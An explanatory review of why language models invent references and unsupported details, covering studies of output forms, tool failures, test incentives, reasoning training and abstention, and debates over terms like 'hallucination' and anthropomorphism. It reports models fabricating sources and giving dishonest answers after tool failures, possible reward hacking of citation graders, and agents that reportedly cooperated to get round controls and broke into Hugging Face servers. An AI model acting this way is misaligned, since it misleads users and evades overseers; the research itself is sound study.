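Explicitly telling models not to guess often didn't help. Usman told six models not to infer the mood and to say so if they had no data on the reaction. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With the strict form, it made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three of the open models. It worked for Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, which left the fields empty. Opus refrained from inferring the mood with or without the instruction. Ten trials per model are enough to detect a change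 as large as Phi-4's, from 100% to 0%, but could easily miss a modest one.

A model cannot comply with both a strict form and a ban that conflicts with it. The results therefore show which instruction the model follows, and are weaker evidence of its general honesty. A clerk might also choose "mixed" if a web page did not accept a blank.

That excuse does not apply to the five open models in a further test by Usman. The software blocked any text that didn't fit the form, but it allowed "insufficient evidence" as an entry for the mood. In about 200 trials, the models never chose that entry for the mood. They could produce the phrase, because they chose it 12 times for a less important field, which asked how controversial the post was.

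A bibliography template puts a model in a similar position, because it has fields for authors, title, journal and year but usually none for "no such paper". Usman did not test a template. But in Naboulsi's study, asking for two citations in a standard format greatly increased fabrication, and that request left a model nearly as little room to say that no such paper existed.

### When a search returns nothing useful

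A model that can search has less need to guess, but it must still detect when a search has failed. Naboulsi cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search a database of cases before answering.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, responds when a tool fails. They asked it questions that it could answer only by calling a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, but the tool never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model always reported the failure honestly. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with a marker such as "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the answers were dishonest by the researchers' definition. Across all eight kinds of failure, the rate was 14.1%.

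The researchers define dishonesty broadly. Their definition includes inventing a balance and blaming a nonexistent policy, but also repeating the unusable value as if it were the answer. Someone told that their balance is "[REDACTED]" will hardly be deceived, so the 45.3% probably overstates the harm.

A short instruction cut the rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. It required the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED", and listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a set way to report a failure, lowered the rate only to 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the prompt. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a named alternative to answering. The citation rule might work better for the same reason if it also told the model what to write, such as "no source known".

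However, every tool call in this experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The experiment would need successful calls to test whether the instruction also makes the model reject good results. A named alternative does not help every model either, since some open models ignored "insufficient evidence".

### Why training favours a guess

Tests usually give a wrong answer the same zero as "I don't know", which rewards guessing. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, the same answer averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so "I don't know" scores higher.

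Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may score lower under its guidelines than a fair answer that contains falsehoods. People learn outside school that bluffing can hurt them, whereas developers judge models mainly by tests like these. The researchers think a few extra tests of honesty would not change much as long as the popular ones reward guessing. They would rather penalize wrong answers in the popular tests and state the penalty in each question. Their argument also applies to models with search, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

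A model's incentive to invent references depends on whether the grader checks them. A model has almost no chance of guessing the full details of a paper it does not know, so an invented reference will get no marks if the grader looks it up. Otherwise it will get the same mark as a real one. Naboulsi set out to test whether post-training teaches models to exploit graders who do not check. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure.

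Some of his evidence fits this explanation. On questions about obscure works, the estimated rate of fabrication was 4.8% for pretrained models and 56.7% after the last stage of post-training. He also trained a simple program to score answers by how their citations looked, without checking whether the cited works exist. It scored the post-trained model's answer above the pretrained model's about 86% of the time. This advantage nearly vanished when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mostly rewarding the number of citations. This shows that a grader that doesn't check citations could encourage fabrication, but not that any developer used one.

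But Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where he thought the incentive to fabricate would be strongest, and it did not. Post-trained models might instead fabricate references because they have learned to comply when users ask for them. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. To settle the question, someone would have to change the rewards during training and see whether fabrication changes too.

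Training models to reason can also make them less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, such as mathematics problems with essential information deleted. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models did better on answerable problems, but their abstention on unanswerable ones was 24% lower on average. Their reasoning traces often contained expressions of doubt, yet their final answers gave a definite figure. Longer traces generally improved accuracy but not abstention, which they sometimes made worse. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

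Kirichenko and colleagues also tested some of the same post-trained models as Naboulsi. They found that the early stages of post-training made the models abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, whereas he found that the same stages led to many more fabricated citations. These results are compatible because post-training makes a model more likely both to say that it does not know and to give a reference.

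More recent results suggest that reasoning models can abstain well. In Usman's study, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort declined to describe the invisible crowd in 98% of its prose answers. Naboulsi also cites a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues in which prompts that permitted abstention raised the abstention rate of frontier models on hard science problems from 0% to 27.3%. Neither study compared the same model before and after reasoning training, so neither measures the effect of that training. But the 24% figure comes from only two open models from early 2025, and it would be a mistake to apply it to current models.

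### Misunderstood or outweighed

A model that invents a reference despite the citation rule may not have understood the rule, or it may have prioritized another demand. If it prioritized another demand, it should obey the rule once that demand is removed.

GPT-5.5 behaved this way. Given the same post and question, it almost never invented a reaction when answering in prose but always did on the strict form. The change of format is very unlikely to have removed its understanding of the difference between having evidence and lacking it. On the support tickets, it even wrote "no quote available" in one field while inventing a mood in another. The best explanation is that its training to complete forms correctly outweighed its training to abstain.

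Whether a model obeys the rule depends on the kind of pressure as well as on the model. Ten of Hintsanen's questions came with a demand for a confident answer, and GPT-4o still obeyed the instruction to abstain on all ten. In Usman's test, four of six models broke an explicit ban when a required field conflicted with it. The two tests used different models and tasks, with few trials, but a fixed format could plausibly influence models more than a user's insistence does. Developers train models to match a format exactly, and the software that reads the result may reject anything else.

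Competing demands may not explain every failure. GPT-3.5 answered 38 of the 100 questions for which it had no supporting text, despite the instruction to abstain and with no form to fill in. If we counted the question itself as a competing demand, no failure could ever be a sign of misunderstanding, because every request for a source contains such a demand. When a model breaks the rule in plain prose and has no other requirement to meet, a poor grasp of the rule is at least as likely an explanation as a competing demand.

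Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a harder case. It described an imaginary crowd in 90% of the trials with the strict form, but never invented anything about the customer whose call nobody had transcribed. Both forms had required fields, so the pressure to complete a form cannot explain the difference. Usman suggests that Sonnet may have learned from safety training that making up what one person said is harmful, but that summarising a crowd is a harmless inference. Sonnet would then be following a narrower rule than "do not report what you have no evidence for". Its behaviour resembles that of the model that abstains for single papers but invents them in long lists, and is the best evidence here that a model had not learned the general rule.

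Some fabricated references can be explained without supposing that the model misunderstood the rule against inventing sources or decided to ignore it. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests in the biomedical test rather than always supplying a reference, yet more than a fifth of the references it gave were false. It may have failed to distinguish those papers from real ones, much as a person can cite a misremembered article in good faith.

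These explanations lead to different remedies. If a form outweighs the rule, its designer can add a field for "no source found". A designer who leaves that field out shares the blame for the invented sources. The field will not help a model that misidentifies an invented paper as a familiar one. That model needs a better signal of when it lacks information, or a catalogue to check against.

None of Naboulsi's four prompts combined a request for two citations with an instruction to say when unsure, although a user compiling a reading list might well include both. Adding such a prompt would test the explanations directly. A model that gives one real reference and states that it has no second has obeyed the rule despite the request for two. If it abstains properly when given only the rule but invents a second reference when also asked for two, the request has outweighed the rule.

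## What the words used for errors lead readers to believe

Critics complain that language such as "the AI hallucinated a source" shifts responsibility away from the people who made the system. For example, a designer who gives a model a form with no field for "no source found" is partly to blame for the reference it invents, but the phrase leaves this out. Critics also say that "hallucinated" is false, since a model does not see things, and that it misleads readers about what models get wrong.

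An expression can be false, misleading or incomplete without having the other two faults. "The sun rose at six" is false if taken literally, but it misleads nobody. "GPT-4.1's reference names a real journal" is true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that the marketing article it cites exists. "An error occurred" is true and doesn't mislead readers about how models work, but it leaves out everyone who could have prevented the error.

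### Five words for one invented article

| Word | The marketing article described with it | What the word suggests in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | GPT-4.1 hallucinated an article by Chitturi and three co-authors. | It perceived something that was not there. |
| Confabulation | GPT-4.1 confabulated an article by Chitturi and three co-authors. | It filled a gap in its memory and took the result for a real memory. |
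| Bullshit | GPT-4.1 was bullshitting when it cited an article by Chitturi and three co-authors. | It did not care whether the article existed. |
| Fabrication | GPT-4.1 fabricated an article by Chitturi and three co-authors. | It made the article up, probably on purpose. |
| Error | GPT-4.1 made an error when it cited an article by Chitturi and three co-authors. | Something about the reference is wrong. |

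The suggestion about perception is wrong, because GPT-4.1 was answering a typed question and had no article in front of it to misperceive. For this reason, von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, calls "hallucination" a category error. He traces the word's use in AI to "Hallucinating Faces", a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade about a program that enlarged small pictures of faces and had to supply pixels the originals lacked.

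But words often acquire technical senses. Nobody who says that a computer has a virus thinks it is ill, and someone who says that a model hallucinated usually means only that it produced a plausible falsehood. The word is true of the marketing article in that sense, though it may still mislead. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Mills and Angell that "hallucination" makes people think a system knows the truth and has briefly lost touch with it. A reader who believes this might expect invented references to be rare and strange, when they are often neither. Mills and Angell prefer the term "AI mirage", which attributes the illusion to the reader instead of the machine.

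Von Csefalvay also thinks that describing errors as symptoms of illness excuses them. Courts relieve defendants of responsibility if a mental disorder kept them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong, and he thinks "hallucination" invites a similar response to software. He would rather say that the model is wrong. Yet he also calls such output "a necessary feature of the architecture", which excuses developers at least as much as a diagnosis would. That claim is also doubtful, because GPT-5-mini often abstained on questions where o4-mini guessed, so developers have some control over how often a model makes things up.

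"Confabulation" comes from neurology, where it refers to patients filling gaps in their memory with false recollections they sincerely believe. According to Freire and colleagues, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and a group led by Smith find it more informative than "hallucination". It fits the invented article fairly well, because GPT-4.1 reproduces famous papers and, for obscure ones, combines pieces of several. It is harder to support the implication that the model sincerely believes what it writes, and the word wrongly implies that the model is damaged, when a model that invents references may be working just as its training has led it to. Von Csefalvay rejects the word as no better than "hallucination", partly because in casual use it can mean lying.

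Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the word "bullshit" in 2024, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In Frankfurt's account, a bullshitter does not care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it. The word therefore implies nothing about perception or memory. Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, in which speakers try to mislead people about their aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that a chatbot's output is at least soft bullshit.

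That applies to all of a chatbot's output, including its correct references, so calling the output "bullshit" doesn't help a reader decide which references to check. Complete indifference to the truth also fits some of the evidence badly. In Naboulsi's study, models apparently became a little more selective about what they cited when they were allowed to abstain, which is hard to explain if nothing in them varied with whether a source was real. But tests that reward guessing do encourage models to do something very like a student's bluffing.

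"Fabrication" has two senses. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if no paper matched it, so by their count a reference can be fabricated without any intention. In a misconduct hearing, fabricating data means making it up on purpose. "A fabricated citation" is therefore less likely to mislead than "the model fabricated a citation", because the first describes the reference and the second seems to describe what the model was trying to do.

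Only "error" suggests nothing doubtful about the model, but it is too general. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, one participant distinguished "mixing up a time zone" from "making an entirely fictional article up". Someone told only that a reference contains an error may spend an hour looking for a made-up article. A short description of what happened avoids both problems, such as "GPT-4.1 gave a reference to an article that does not exist".

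### The case for plainer words

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, want people to describe software by what it does and to credit thinking and acting to the people who use it. They would replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output", "model mistakes" with "model errors", "answer" with "output" and "prompt" with "text input". An "AI agent", meaning a model connected to software that lets it book flights or send messages, becomes a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They admit some of these phrases are clunky but don't entirely mind, because they want people to stop and think about what the technology does.

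One of their reasons is that software does not perceive anything. Another is that describing a machine as acting often hides the interests and goals of people. They also hold that a system produces desirable and undesirable text in the same way, and that the difference exists only for the people who interpret the text.

"Undesirable output" avoids the false suggestion about perception, but it could also mean an insult or instructions for making a bomb. Whether it fits also depends on what the user wants. A novelist who asks for the bibliography of an imaginary professor would be pleased with the marketing article, even though it doesn't exist. The claim that only the interpreter can find a difference between true and false references is too strong. The procedure for choosing tokens may be the same for both, but the activations differ enough for Chen and colleagues' probes to detect many wrong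 details.

Their advice on agency can also move responsibility to the wrong person. They would change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT". In the case of a lawyer's invented cases, the same change gives "the lawyer used ChatGPT to write the brief". That rightly holds the lawyer responsible, but it leaves out OpenAI, as the original wording did. To include the developer, a writer has to say what it did, such as how it trained the model or what it told customers about the risk.

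Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, focus more on researchers' assumptions than on their vocabulary. Two of these assumptions are that a model must reason in human language and that tests designed for people are the right tests for models. As an alternative to the first, they describe work by Hao and colleagues, who fed a model's internal state back in as its next input without first turning it into a word.

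To find out how common human-like language is, Ibrahim and Cheng's 2025 preprint used an automatic measure called AnthroScore. The program hides the name of a system in a sentence and asks a small language model which pronouns would fit the gap:

score = log(probability of a human pronoun, such as "he" or "she" ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun, such as "it")

Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero, meaning it treated the system more like a person than a thing.

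| Abstracts | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-science preprints that mention a system, network or model, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those that mention large language models, same period | over 40% | 48% |
| Papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology research, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

In the ACL Anthology, the rate was highest in research on interpreting models, ethics and dialogue systems, and lowest in older fields such as syntax. The counts show that specialists also write this way, and increasingly often, but they do not show what specialists believe. The measure also depends on how a sentence treats the system, so it could easily miss a phrase like "hallucinations in the output". The counts do not show that such language has held research back, either. Ibrahim and Cheng say that ideas borrowed from human cognition have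 led to major advances, and in the published version they describe the assumptions as "often useful".

### The dispute over Patel's "civilizations"

These arguments reached a much larger audience in August 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a "plain English" account, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026). Patel wrote that groups of agents formed three successive civilizations, and that the agents "became giddy with excitement", "desperately wanted" things and "died trying".

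Seth replied the next day that the account was "dangerously misleading". His post, most of which Marcus (2026) reprints in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, makes all three complaints. Seth says the language is false because agents feel nothing and were never alive. He says it could lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and to demand rights for software that supposedly dies. He also says it distracts from the lax testing arrangements that let the agents out.

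Seth's list of unacceptable phrases mixes two kinds of word. "Giddy" describes a feeling, so Patel would need evidence of feelings to use it literally. "Discovered", "assumed" and "figure out" may describe only how a system gets and uses information. When Claude works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, researchers can find the intermediate step and change it, whether or not Claude feels anything. Seth rejects both kinds because, he says, agents follow their code as water runs down a slope. But water's path can be predicted from the slope, whereas Seth himself writes that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things".

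Patel defended himself in an addendum that Wright (2026) quotes at length in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He said he would readily call an alien species that behaved like this a civilization, and he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when "a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts". This is a reasonable defence of "planned" and "cooperated", but not of "giddy". Wright adds that the agents' own messages used words such as "collective" and "sacrifice". That is weak evidence for Patel's description, because models learn to write from human text and can describe their own behavior inaccurately, as Claude did when it wrote that it had carried the one.

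Others cared most about blame. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that talk of what agents want draws attention to "the wrong problem and the wrong solution", and that the cause was a race between laboratories that rewards speed over security. Matthew Kenney complained that such talk shifts blame from the company to "some abstract entity". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied to Kenney on 1 September that there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He wrote that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and stupid than they are. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

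Kenney and Shevlin could both be right, because Kenney was talking about responsibility and Shevlin about prediction. The sentence "OpenAI ran agents that worked together to get round its controls" describes the agents as cooperating and still names OpenAI as the company that ran them. People say that a dog wanted the sausages without excusing the owner who left the gate open, and an owner who knows what the dog wants has, if anything, more reason to shut the gate.

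Hurley found no simple way to predict who took which side. The day before Patel's account appeared, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who like Shevlin works at Google DeepMind, asked safety researchers to stop using words such as "suicide". At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, insisted that the technology is a tool, while a researcher who posts as Roon thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future.

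The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) gave the fullest argument that human-like descriptions predict AI agents' behavior well. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, he compares such descriptions to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which nobody takes as a claim about the company's inner life. He argues that someone who thought of the agents as broadly human-like could easily explain why some sacrificed themselves for the group, why planners and executors emerged, and why some agents refused to cooperate. In his view, someone who thought of them as ordinary programs would need a new theory for each of these behaviors.

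But a view that can explain both self-sacrifice and refusal after the event would not have helped anyone predict which would happen. Comparing models with people may help readers foresee that agents trained on human text will divide up work, but it misleads them about references, because a person who supplies a volume, an issue and page numbers has usually seen the article.

### Experiments on wording

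Much of this dispute is about how readers react, which researchers can measure. The best evidence concerns responsibility. In Petersen and Almor's (2025) *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, people read a short story in which "Dr. AI" gave dangerous health advice. One version described the AI as an agent and the other as an instrument. Readers then judged how much responsibility the AI, its maker and the patients each bore. Freire and colleagues report that the wording influenced how people divided responsibility between the AI and its creators.

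*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reported a similar effect in an earlier experiment. Participants read about an artwork made with an AI system, which was described either as a tool used by a human artist or as an artist itself, with human-like qualities. Those who read about an AI artist saw the system as more human-like and gave it more responsibility for the work. However, the two descriptions differed by much more than a word, and people may not assign credit for a picture the way they assign blame for a false reference.

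The evidence on trust is less direct. Freire and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked people what mental capacities ChatGPT has and measured how often they took its advice. People who credited it with more knowledge, memory and reasoning took more advice. Those who credited it with more emotion took slightly less, and those who believed more strongly that it was conscious did not take more. If these beliefs affect trust, "the model knows the literature" is riskier than "the model was giddy" for someone deciding whether to rely on a reference. But the study did not manipulate these beliefs, and people who already find ChatGPT useful may be more willing to say that it knows things.

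Seeing an error can greatly reduce people's trust in a model, whatever they call the error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that their experience of false output had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some in the last group had not known that models make things up, and seem to have lost trust when they saw an example in the survey.

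*Who's Sorry Now* compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot, but did not vary how its error was described. When the chatbot had made something up, participants showed no statistically significant preference for any of the three apologies. Many distinguished between the code, the programmers and others when they assigned blame, so an apology from "the system" may not stop readers from thinking about its makers.

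There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that new vocabulary will change much. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that people attribute minds to chatbots even when they know better, because throughout human evolution only living creatures produced fluent and responsive language. On this hypothesis, people react to how the system behaves rather than to what they believe about it, so better interfaces would help more than better education. A chatbot that apologises in the first person would then cancel much of the effect of a journalist's careful wording. The argument applies less to people who only read about a chatbot's mistakes, such as a judge reading a report on invented cases, because they see the journalist's words rather than the chatbot's.

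None of these experiments changed only the word for a model's error, so there is little direct evidence about the effects of "hallucination" and its alternatives. A simple experiment would give several groups the same account of the marketing article, with "hallucinated", "fabricated" or "got wrong" as the only difference. Researchers could ask participants who was at fault, then give them a new list of references from the same model and record which ones they checked. This would test the complaints about blame and about misleading readers separately.

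### Marked terms

Some philosophers keep the mental word but add a qualifying prefix. David Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, and he leaves open whether the system has real beliefs. The term gives a definition to the informal claim that a system behaves "as if" it believes something. It also fits the view, close to Shanahan's, that writers should be more cautious about using "belief" for some systems than for others.

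Under this definition, not every output expresses a quasi-belief. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, and nobody could sensibly interpret that as a belief in any of them. GPT-4.1 has a quasi-belief that the Chitturi article exists if it names that article every time someone repeats the question about marketing, relies on it in later answers and defends it when a user objects, but not if it names a different article each time. A writer therefore has to ask a model the question more than once before saying that it "quasi-believed" the answer.

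By contrast, Freire and colleagues accept ordinary mental words as shorthand, provided the writer makes clear that they describe what a system can do, not what lies behind it. This is easier to read than adding "quasi-" to every mental word, but readers have to remember the qualification. With "quasi-belief", they see the qualification each time, though they may stop noticing it, as they have stopped noticing the "artificial" in "artificial intelligence". Neither practice deals with responsibility, because "GPT-4.1 quasi-believed that the article existed" leaves out OpenAI, just as "believed" would.
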